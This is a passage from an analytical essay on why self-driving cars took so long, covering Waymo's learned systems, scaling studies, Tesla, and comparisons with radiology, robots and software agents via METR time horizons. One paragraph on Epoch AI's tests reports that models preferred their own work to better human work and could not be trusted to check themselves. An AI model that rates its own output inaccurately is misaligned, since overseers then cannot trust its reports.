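Lack of ability best explains the delay up to 2019. The most advanced company was still using safety drivers in the state with the friendliest rules, and the others were well behind it. Scientific American notes that by 2018 the heads of Waymo, GM, Ford and the developer Aurora were already lowering expectations, after finding the technical requirements far more complicated than expected. Caution after the death in Tempe may have added a year or so to the delay in Phoenix.

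From 2020 to 2022 the causes were mixed. Waymo's software was good enough for the Phoenix suburbs but not yet for the center of a large city, and the cost of closing that gap drove out Uber, Lyft and Ford. Trust and law had their greatest effect in 2023 and 2024, when Cruise's collapse removed the only other large driverless service in the country. Cruise had already started service in Austin, and riders there then had to wait until March 2025 for Waymo.

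Since 2025, the speed of expansion has depended in large part on cost, because Waymo has had to buy thousands of cars and build depots for them. Laws have determined which states get the service and have kept it out of New York and Boston. Ability is still a limit in freeway work zones and snow. The car central to the original promises, one that a family could buy and send anywhere, does not exist because nobody has yet built software that could drive it, not because of state rules or carmakers' budgets.

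## Whether learned driving systems have shortened the work

Waymo now needs far less time to open in a new city than it did before 2024, and its switch to large neural networks is probably one of the main reasons. It is less clear whether these networks have made rare situations easier to handle. If engineers still have to find and fix such cases one at a time, each further tenfold cut in failures will continue to take a lot of work. But the delays of the 2010s are a poor guide to the next ten years if a model that has learned enough about the world can handle most odd scenes without special preparation.

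### From separate modules to large networks

Around 2015, developers divided driving software into three main parts. A perception module found and labeled objects in the sensor data, a prediction module estimated where they would go, and a planning module chose a path. Some parts were already trained networks, but engineers wrote many of the planner's rules by hand. A detailed map supplied the positions of lanes, signs and traffic lights.

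Suppose such a car comes to a closed lane where a worker is waving traffic across a solid yellow line. The perception module detects cones and a pedestrian, and the prediction module calculates that the pedestrian could step into the road. The planner has rules against crossing the line and driving close to pedestrians, so the car stops. The planner gets no information about the wave, because the perception module sends it an object's type, position and speed but not what a person's gesture means. Engineers could add a detector for waving arms and a rule that lets a wave override the line, but they would then need more rules for a worker who holds up a sign or points with a flashlight.

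*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists weaknesses of the modular design, including information lost between modules and errors that build up from one module to the next. Waymo moved away from the modular design in stages. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in March 2026 that the minivans in its 2020 service near Phoenix still ran many small models. The next generation, which Waymo took into the hardest parts of San Francisco, made AI the backbone of the system.

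Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's current design. One network combines camera, lidar and radar data to produce a list of objects and long strings of numbers that can encode details no engineer has named. A second network, a vision-language model, interprets camera images. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini, so it also draws on what Gemini learned from text and pictures. A third network uses the results from both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path. These models are too big for a car's computer, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

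In the closed-lane scene, the vision-language model could recognize that the worker is directing traffic and pass this on as a hint, so nobody would have to write a rule for each gesture. The model is too slow to steer, so the faster network handles the moment-to-moment driving. A separate safety layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and it would have to allow for a worker's right to direct cars across a painted line.

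The new design has not made such scenes easy on the road. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) gave a police officer's hand signals as an example of what vision-language models help with. Yet in the crash that led to one of Waymo's November recalls, the car had lost sight of an officer directing traffic. It had followed the officer's signals correctly until then, which a 2015 design might not have done.

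### What more data and computing buy

The best evidence on whether bigger models drive better comes from two 2025 studies, neither of which tested its models on the road. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models at Waymo on recordings of the company's safety drivers. Each model received five seconds of the surrounding road users' movements and predicted the next 11 seconds for eight of them, step by step, much as a language model predicts the next word.

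The prediction error fell steadily as the researchers used more computing. They then adapted the models to drive a simulated car through 30-second scenes. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or got much further or much less far than the human driver had. Failures also fell, roughly following the formula:

failures = K + a × C^(−b)

Here C is the computing used in training, and a, b and K are constants that fit the data. If K is zero, each nine takes 10^(1/b) times as much computing as the last, or 100 times as much if b is 0.5. Karpathy's rule of equal work per nine would then hold only if the price of computing fell by the same factor with each nine. If K is above zero, no amount of computing brings failures below K. A formula with K above zero fitted the results better, though Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that K comes mainly from limited data and simplified inputs.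 They also caution that they tested too narrow a range of computing to establish a law.

Naumann and colleagues at Nvidia got a more discouraging result from a simpler system. Their models turned camera images directly into a path for the next three seconds. Doubling the recordings from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the error at the end of that path from 0.936 to only 0.912 meters, less than 3%. They estimated that a further 5% improvement would take another 273,000 hours of recordings. A larger model matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours.

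| | Baniodeh and colleagues | Naumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 447,000 hours | 16 to 8,192 hours |
| Input | Objects already detected, road layout, traffic lights | Camera images, speed, intended maneuver |
| Model size | 0.9 to 118 million parameters | 18 or 32 million parameters |
| Error on recorded drives | Fell with computing | Fell with data, but ever more slowly |
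| Driving in simulation | Failures fell with computing | No improvement beyond 256 hours of data |

In simulation, the Nvidia models left the road about once per kilometer, on highways with hardly any traffic. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to gaps in the recordings. People seldom let a car drift toward the edge of the road, so a model that only copies them gets few examples of how to recover. When it makes a small mistake, it ends up somewhere unfamiliar and makes a bigger one. The usual remedy is to let the model practice in a simulator and reward it for driving well, as Waymo does. The plateau is therefore better evidence about pure imitation than about learned driving in general.

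Neither study shows that scale alone solves the long tail. At the same computing budget, the best driving model in Waymo's study was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data. Baniodeh and colleagues think one reason may be that most driving data show dull situations such as going straight, so a model needs a lot of data to learn the uncommon ones. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenes to the training data helped more than adding random ones. Developers evidently still have to look for rare cases, even if they no longer write a rule for each.

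### Knowledge from text and video

A model that has learned about the world from other sources might need fewer of those cases. This applies Patel's point about common sense to cars. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of systems that combine vision, language and driving, calls these systems particularly promising for rare and ambiguous situations.

*CLAP* (2026) is more critical, saying that such systems do well on standard benchmarks but become substantially worse in long-tail scenes because those scenes differ from their training data. *CLAP* proposes a remedy for this weakness, which is a reason to emphasize it, but Dolgov's experience at Waymo is consistent with this criticism. Waymo built an experimental model called EMMA by retraining Gemini to produce driving paths from camera images. Dolgov said that a model like this drives well in normal conditions,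 which he found "mind-blowingly impressive", but is "orders of magnitude away" from what a car needs to drive alone.

Dolgov's assessment fits both views of the long tail. General knowledge gave EMMA ordinary driving skill with little extra work, whereas a team in 2010 would have needed years to develop it. But it did not provide the remaining nines of reliability. Dolgov thinks this level of skill might be enough for driver assistance.

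Waymo also uses general models to create practice material. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. An engineer can describe a scene in words, and the simulator produces matching camera and lidar data. It can simulate events that Waymo's cars may never have recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, and it can convert ordinary dashcam video into what the car's own sensors would have captured.

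Waymo's simulator makes rare scenes much easier to practice, though someone still has to request them. Waymo's examples included a flooded street, a hazard that also led it to recall its cars in 2026. The company gave no figures for how much the simulator had improved its cars' driving. Waymo says simulation cannot replace driverless miles on real roads. That view favors Waymo, which has driven the most such miles, but the recalls support it.

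### How long each new city takes

If learned systems carry over between cities, each new city should take less work than the last. Waymo does not publish the hours its engineers spend on a city, so calendar time is a rough substitute.

| City | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Families ride in test cars, 2017 | Driverless rides for the public, October 2020 | About 3 years |
| San Francisco | Extensive testing, 2021 | Open to everyone, June 2024 | About 3 years |
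| San Diego | Mapping and testing announced, November 2025 | Open to everyone, October 2026 | 11 months |
| Dallas | Cars begin driving empty, late 2025 | First riders, February 2026 | About 3 months |
| Nashville | Cars begin driving empty, February 2026 | First riders, by April 2026 | About 2 months |

The rows for Dallas and Nashville cover only the last stage, after most of the testing. The fairest comparison is between San Francisco and San Diego, though their start dates are not quite equivalent. Waymo had already sent cars to San Diego in early 2025. Insurance Journal's *Alphabet’s Waymo to Test Autonomous Driving Technology in New Cities* (2025) reported that fewer than ten cars would go to each city on that tour, with people driving them at first. According to Engadget's *Waymo to test its driverless system in ten new cities in 2025*, Waymo wanted to check that its system performed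 well in San Diego "without having a ton of prior driving information". Counted from that visit, San Diego took about 21 months, still much less than San Francisco.

Waymo also began working on many cities at once. Dolgov recalled that it took about eight years to go from the first driverless operation to carrying outside riders in four cities. In early 2026, Waymo opened four cities in one day.

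Some skeptics suspected in 2025 that Waymo's results depended on special attention to every street and block, which would be impractical worldwide. They were partly right about the preparation, since people drive the routes and map every street in detail before a launch, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. Waymo says the map is only one of several inputs and its cars can cope when a street has changed.

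But mapping a street is a much smaller job than adapting the software to it. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) says the company compares its driving in each new city with an established baseline and adjusts the software where needed. It also says these adjustments "are becoming fewer with every city". Waymo gives no count, but its pace of expansion makes the claim believable. It could hardly have opened four cities in a day, or added 250 square miles across five cities in a week, if engineers had to tune the software block by block.

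Some places still take longer. Waymo announced San Diego, Las Vegas and Detroit together in November 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo Coming to Detroit, San Diego, and Las Vegas* (2025). Las Vegas had riders by October 2026, so it is probably the fifteenth city on Waymo's list, rather than San José. Detroit still had no riders. Dolgov says cold winters are among the conditions that carry over least well, because the cars need heated sensors, ways to clean them and better control on slippery roads, none of which comes from a language model. He also said that Waymo could not simply put its San Francisco software into a car in London, although computers adapt easily to driving on the left. Waymo aims to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028.

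### Cameras alone or many sensors

Tesla bet that a learned system could avoid city-by-city preparation. Its cars rely on cameras, without lidar or detailed maps, and a single network, which engineers call an end-to-end system, turns the images into steering commands. In principle, once the system can drive in one city it can drive in all of them, and every Tesla on the road can receive it as an update. Karpathy said in October 2025 that he still considered this the more scalable approach, though he had spent five years developing it and may be biased toward it.

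Tesla has delivered the supervised version of this idea. Its driver assistance works across the country, well enough for owners like Hashimi to use it on most trips. The unsupervised version has spread one city at a time, like Waymo's. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's taxis had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised by late July 2026 and more than a million, in six cities, by September 3. If the 10 million miles that Tesla announced in December were all unsupervised, that total must have kept growing by about 20% a week. This is possible, since it grew about that fast in August.

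Tesla's taxi service opened about five years after the date Musk had set for a million robotaxis, and on a much smaller scale. But it expanded from one city to eight in 17 months, far faster than Waymo's first expansion. A company that starts late can use better AI from the beginning, so Tesla's speed is some evidence that newer methods shorten the work. The evidence would be stronger if Tesla published enough safety data to show that its cars drive as well as Waymo's.

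Waymo argues that cameras are not enough. Lidar works in the dark, and radar can detect a car through fog that hides it from a camera. Dolgov described a Waymo that slowed for a pedestrian hidden behind a bus because its lidar had bounced under the bus and picked up a faint trace of the person's moving feet. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. His objection also applies to newer rivals such as Wayve and Waabi.

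The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Waymo's system is also end-to-end in the sense that engineers can train all its parts together for the final task. Waymo adds an explicit list of objects and roads, which the safety layer can check and the simulator can reproduce with little computation. When a network without this list produces a bad path, engineers have a much harder time finding out why.

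People drive with their eyes, so cameras could in principle be enough if the software were as good as a human brain. Extra sensors let a company start before its software is that good. The main argument against them used to be their high cost, but Dolgov says that Waymo's latest set costs a fraction of the previous one and about as much as a high-end driver-assistance system. Axios notes that Waymo would benefit if regulators adopted its standards, and that rapid advances in AI could still prove Waymo wrong. Tesla's late start does not show that cameras are insufficient, because the two companies also differ in their maps, software and testing.

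### What made 2026 faster

Some of Waymo's launch dates depended on permits. Waymo received its final approval for San Diego in August 2026 (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*) and invited its first riders there on September 1. But six of the ten cities where Waymo launched in 2026 are in Texas and Florida, which had allowed driverless cars for years, so a change in the law cannot explain the timing of those launches.

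New vehicles did not start the acceleration. In March, Dolgov said that the Ojai, Waymo's purpose-built van, was not yet open to the public, and by April the company was operating in 11 cities with its old Jaguars. Washenko (2026) reports in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* that the van became available to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles only in August. Its cheaper equipment should matter more for the size of the fleet from 2027 on.

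Money helped, since Waymo could not have prepared so many cities at once without it. According to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*, the company raised $16 billion in February 2026. Its cars were already driving in Miami with no one inside by then, so this round cannot have paid for the first of the new cities. But Alphabet and earlier investors had already been funding the company.

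Better models are the most plausible reason that the same software could work in so many places, but they do not fully explain the timing. Waymo adopted its AI-centered design before it opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024, and its rapid expansion began more than a year later. In between, it kept improving the models, gathered tens of millions of driverless miles, and learned to run depots and to train partners. Because these happened together, nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. A direct test would be to run the current software in a city where it had never driven, before any local adjustment, and publish how often it failed there compared with earlier versions.

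## Whether other fields show the same delay

Some kinds of AI have been as slow as self-driving cars to become dependable, and others have been much faster. Programmers began to let AI agents write most of their code within months, while engineers have worked for decades on robots that handle everyday objects. The delay tends to be longest where nobody can easily check a result before it takes effect. Physical action and high stakes also matter, but they explain less of the difference.

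### What each view leads us to expect

Driving is physical, and mistakes can kill people. Warehouse and home robots also do physical work, but a dropped parcel seldom hurts anyone. Reading medical scans is done on a screen, but mistakes are dangerous. Programming and mathematics are not physical, and mistakes in them are usually harmless if someone finds them in time.

The table shows what someone holding each view should expect in each field. Delay here means the time between a convincing demonstration and use without a person checking every result.

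| Field | If the gap is general | If driving is unusual | If law, cost and trust cause the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Long | Long | Long, but shorter where rules are light |
| Warehouse and household robots | Long | Medium | Short in warehouses, longer in homes |
| Medical scans | Long | Medium | Long, even once the software is accurate |
| Software and mathematics | Long | Short | Short |

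The column for a general gap is based on the strong claim that most AI products need about a decade. Karpathy's narrower version is consistent with a short delay for a parcel-sorting robot.

Software and warehouses are the most useful tests, because the views differ most on them. A warehouse owner needs no special permit to try a robot and can keep the public away from it. If robots are late even in warehouses, law and public trust can't be the main reason, though cost still could be.

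### Tesla's progress next to software's

The most direct comparison is *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated how quickly the time horizon was growing in several fields, using existing benchmarks and, for driving, data from Tesla owners.

| Field | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and competition mathematics | 2 to 6 months | 4 to 64 times |
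| Tesla's driver assistance | About 20 months | 1.5 times |

Tesla's horizon doubled 0.6 times a year, the slowest progress METR found. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 3.5 in three years, while the horizon in a field where it doubled every four months would grow by a factor of 512.

METR could not give a Tesla test tasks, so it calculated the driving horizon from disengagements. It took the average distance between them from a website that collects owners' reports and data from two apps. It gave city and highway driving equal weight and converted miles into minutes by assuming speeds of 30 and 60 miles per hour. It counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

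If disengagements come at a constant rate, on average every k minutes, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). That chance falls to one half when:

t = k × ln 2, or about 0.69k

For example, a car whose owner takes over every 100 city miles goes 200 minutes between disengagements, so its 50% horizon is about 139 minutes.

Disengagement counts have their usual problems, and owners may also switch the software on only where they expect it to work. METR was more concerned that Tesla was the wrong company to measure, because Waymo was probably far ahead but did not publish the necessary data. The other fields also had an advantage because benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, which helps developers train on similar ones. Part of the difference between Tesla and software may therefore come from measuring Tesla on real roads and software on tests.

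METR's driving horizon is also a poor guide to when a car can operate without a driver. At 30 miles per hour, the human rate of one crash every 262,000 miles corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 6,000 hours. A car with a two-hour horizon would need between 11 and 12 doublings to match that, which would take 19 years at Tesla's pace. Yet Tesla was running some taxis without an employee on board by early 2026. Most disengagements would not have ended in a crash, and Tesla could choose the streets for its taxis. The horizon is a better measure of how often owners felt they had to step in.

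### What a 50% horizon leaves out

A car that fails on half its trips is useless as a taxi, however long the trips are. METR therefore also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025), gives METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. But METR's statistical model allows a rough estimate. In this model, the odds of failure rise by a constant factor each time the task gets twice as long, and on METR's software tasks that factor averaged about e^0.6, or 1.8. To succeed with probability p, an agent needs tasks shorter than its 50% horizon by a factor of:

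2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / 0.6)

The table applies this formula to GPT-5 and to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week.

| Success rate | GPT-5 | Agent with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 40 hours |
| 80% | 28 minutes | 8 hours |
| 90% | 11 minutes | 3 hours |
| 99% | 41 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3 seconds | 49 seconds |

The estimate of 28 minutes is close to the 25 minutes METR measured, but the last two rows are extrapolations. If they are roughly right, an agent that can attempt a week's work is 99.9% reliable only on jobs that take a person less than a minute.

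Agents are at about that level, according to METR's latest results, which it published on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they could complete was doubling every 3.6 months. METR had warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added much longer tasks.

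Under the formula, each additional nine of reliability on tasks of a given length takes about 3.8 doublings, or 14 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Karpathy's recollection of Tesla implies 20 to 30 months per nine. Software agents may have to improve one nine at a time, as cars did, but they seem to be improving faster.

Statisticians have questioned how literally to take these horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3,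 but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the difference between 3.6 months and Tesla's 20 months.

### Radiologists and the machines that read scans

The best-known forecast about medical AI came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, and both deadlines have now passed.

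Hinton's prediction about accuracy was too early for at least one common kind of scan. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*, a 2021 review by Freeman and colleagues, covered 36 AI systems. Of these, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and none matched two or more radiologists deciding together.

Later results were much better. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, software estimated the cancer risk in each scan for one group, and then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported 29% more cancers detected and 44% fewer readings in the group with AI. A radiologist still read every scan in that group, but most scans no longer had a second reader, so the number of readings fell from about two per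 scan to just over one.

A simple accuracy score would be misleading here, as it was for Vance's examples. The ordinary readings in the trial found cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women, so a program that called every scan healthy would agree with those readings about 99.5% of the time, more than two nines, while missing every cancer.

People accept much lower reliability in radiology than in driving. The American Cancer Society estimates that screening mammograms miss about one breast cancer in eight, so they detect less than 90 percent, or one nine. If the number of nines required explained the whole delay, software should have replaced radiologists long before it replaced drivers.

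In one narrow area of medicine, software started working alone early. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, to give a result without a doctor reading the image. In its main trial, it caught about 87% of the patients who had more than mild damage and cleared about 90% of those who did not. This modest accuracy was acceptable, even though patients' sight was at stake, because mistakes could usually be corrected in time. A patient with a positive result sees an eye doctor, and one with a negative result is tested again in a year. The damage usually develops slowly, so the next test can catch much of what the last one missed.

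Hinton's advice about training radiologists was worse than his forecast of the software's accuracy. Deena Mousa (2025) reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025 and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000, up 48% since 2015. Mousa attributes the continued demand partly to software that loses accuracy in new hospitals and partly to cautious regulators and insurers. Reading scans also took only 36% of radiologists' time in one study. Even if software did all of this reading, a 56% rise in demand for their other work would keep every radiologist busy.

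Employment is therefore a poor test of what the software can do. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis. That narrower claim came true for some tasks within ten years, but he was still wrong to infer that hospitals would need no new radiologists.

### Robots that carry and robots that handle

Robots have succeeded in warehouses where their surroundings are simple. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Many of these robots carry shelves or carts across floors the company has laid out for them, much as airport shuttles drive on closed tracks. Robot vacuum cleaners could be sold as early as 2002 because a missed patch of carpet does no harm and the owner can run the machine again.

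Handling varied objects has taken much longer. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded all 50 towels it was given, none of which it had seen before, but it took about 25 minutes over each. Brooks, who began building humanoid robots in 1992, reproduces a slide from 1998 that he considers nearly the same sales pitch as today's.

In January 2026 Brooks listed the shortcomings of humanoid robots. Most robots in their makers' videos picked things up slowly, with a simple pinch. The robots could not get up after a fall or recharge themselves, and their batteries lasted minutes rather than hours. The companies' plans for homes all involved a person controlling the robot remotely, which in a car would be remote driving rather than remote assistance. Brooks expects the dexterity of robots in use to improve markedly but to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

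Some of these companies have reported practical work, although Brooks wrote that many had shown none. Agility Robotics reported in late 2025 that its two-legged robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic bins at a warehouse in Georgia. The robot maker Figure said its machines had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in about 1,250 hours. Figure's target was to place more than 99% of the parts correctly. At 72 parts an hour, that would still allow about seven mistakes in a ten-hour shift. A factory can tolerate these mistakes if a worker or a sensor notices each one, so 99% accuracy may be enough there.

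These were real jobs, but each robot repeated one task in a place that engineers had prepared. Homes are much less predictable, and the stakes there aren't low, because a heavy robot can fall on someone. Pressing the emergency stop makes this worse, since a walking robot that loses power may collapse. Makers can reduce the danger by building lighter robots, but a light robot can't support an elderly person getting out of bed, which is one of the main uses makers advertise.

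Brooks has been too pessimistic before, and he used to sell robots of a different design. Caution from humanoid makers is stronger evidence because it goes against their interests. Brooks quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal story in which Pras Velagapudi of Agility said his company had been trying to work out how to make a humanoid do useful work. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs the household robot company Weave, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s. One chief executive nevertheless predicted that humanoids would be in 10% of US households by 2030.

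Robots that handle objects have been slow to arrive, even in warehouses, where operators faced few legal obstacles and had an obvious interest in saving labor. This counts against the view that law and trust cause most delays. It also counts against high stakes as the main explanation, since a robot that drops a towel can pick it up again.

### Software with a test to pass

The best evidence against a universal ten-year delay comes from software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner, who created the programming tool Bun, described how he translated about 535,000 lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days. He was the only engineer, and he supervised Anthropic's Claude while it did the work. They averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could write or read carefully.

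Translating a program suits AI unusually well because the old version shows what the new one should do. An engineer can run both on the same input and compare the results. Mathematics can offer an even better check, since a proof-checking program rejects any step that does not follow from the earlier ones. A mathematician can therefore rely on a proof that passes the check even if the system that wrote it fails most of the time, like the agent in the earlier example that retries until it passes a test.

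AI has had less success on work without such a check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November tests included tasks that required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Narayanan says AI in law is limited by the lack of a quick check to learn from, and that explanation would apply here too.

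Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar weakness when it gave six models tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees on any task. Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so they could not be trusted to check their own work.

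AI companies see the same unevenness in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how much coding agents had sped up the company's work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of new models, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the systems that run finished models. Engineers can usually test that kind of code, so agents can fail even at tasks whose results can be checked well.

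An agent that succeeds on about half of OpenAI's three-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of about three hours, much shorter than METR's estimate of a working week. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is even wider at 80% success. His ratios imply that on September 1 a benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, but the horizon for real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

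Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap. He converted scores on Epoch's index into time horizons instead of using horizons that METR had measured. Some real tasks may also be impossible, for instance because the researcher's idea was wrong. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80% at any length, so its 80% horizon would not measure its ability. Even so, METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work and has found that agents do worse on messy ones.

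Google researchers tested a separate problem, consistency, in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of each question. That is a drop from about one and a half nines to less than one. Small, scattered errors would be enough to cause a drop of this size, since a model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would get five out of five right on 86% of questions.

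These questions were harder than a random selection because the researchers built them from ones that some model had already answered incorrectly. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Perception may therefore explain part of what looks like a difficulty with physical work.

### Whether people still expect too much

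In *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. If AI developers always needed longer than people thought, most of these forecasts should have been too optimistic. The public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, missed by the most. AI experts did better but were also too cautious. Company leaders were the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly.

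Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two passed $100 billion in July. Todd also underestimated AI progress. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

Cotra, who now works at METR, had a similar experience. In January 2026, she forecast that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March she thought this much too conservative. METR's November result of about a working week, or 40 hours, was already near the top of her range, although the new tasks make the comparison inexact.

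These results refute the idea that forecasters always overestimate AI, but the forecasts about cars concerned something different. Benchmark scores and revenue can rise while people still check a model's work, whereas the car companies promised a product that nobody would have to check. A forecaster could easily be too pessimistic about benchmarks and too optimistic about when agents can work unsupervised, and Todd's review does not test forecasts of unsupervised work.

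### Which feature tracks the delay

The table compares the fields again, with open-ended research separated from software that has a good automatic test.

| Field | Physical | Mistakes can kill | Cheap check before the result takes effect | State of unattended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Yes | Yes | No | Taxis in limited areas |
| Robots that handle objects | Yes | Seldom | Sometimes | A few repetitive jobs |
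| Medical scans | No | Yes | Seldom | A few narrow tests |
| Software and mathematics with a good test | No | Seldom | Yes | Large jobs with little review |
| Open-ended research | No | Seldom | No | Still below the human standard |

The last two rows are the most informative to compare because they differ mainly in whether the work is easy to check. The same models can be excellent at one kind of work and unreliable at the other. Neither physical action nor danger can explain that difference, so the lack of an easy check is the best single indicator of delay.

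The need for physical action is the second-best explanation for the delay. A person can usually see at a glance whether a robot has folded a towel, but each attempt takes time and may break something, whereas a coding agent can make thousands of attempts overnight. Robots therefore learn slowly even when their work is easy to judge. METR found its slowest progress in self-driving, the one physical field it measured on real roads. High stakes explain the least, since robots were late even at harmless jobs, while AI eye screening arrived early despite being a serious job. Stakes still determine how reliable a product must be when nobody can check its work.

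The pattern fits somewhat better with the view that driving is unusual than with the strong claim of a general ten-year gap. But driving is less unusual than Christiano suggested, because a lot of office work also can't be checked quickly. Law and cost matter most in medicine, where some software has for years been accurate enough to help, but a doctor still signs the report.

Four fields are too few to prove any of this. If a robot's work counts as easy to check, then the two high-stakes fields among the original four, driving and medical scans, are also the only two where work is hard to check, so comparing the four can't separate the effects of these two features. If a robot's work counts as hard to check, an explanation with a starting value and one effect for each of the three features has four adjustable numbers, enough to fit any four delays perfectly. Even if none of the features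 mattered, software would have a one-in-four chance of coming first.

AI progress can also differ widely between fields that look alike on all three features. Operating a computer through its screen is harmless, involves no machinery and is often easy to check, yet METR found time horizons there 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning. One cause may have been clicking in the wrong place, which contributed to about three quarters of the failures in one sample. Computers beat the best human players at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019, although all three are games with clear winners.
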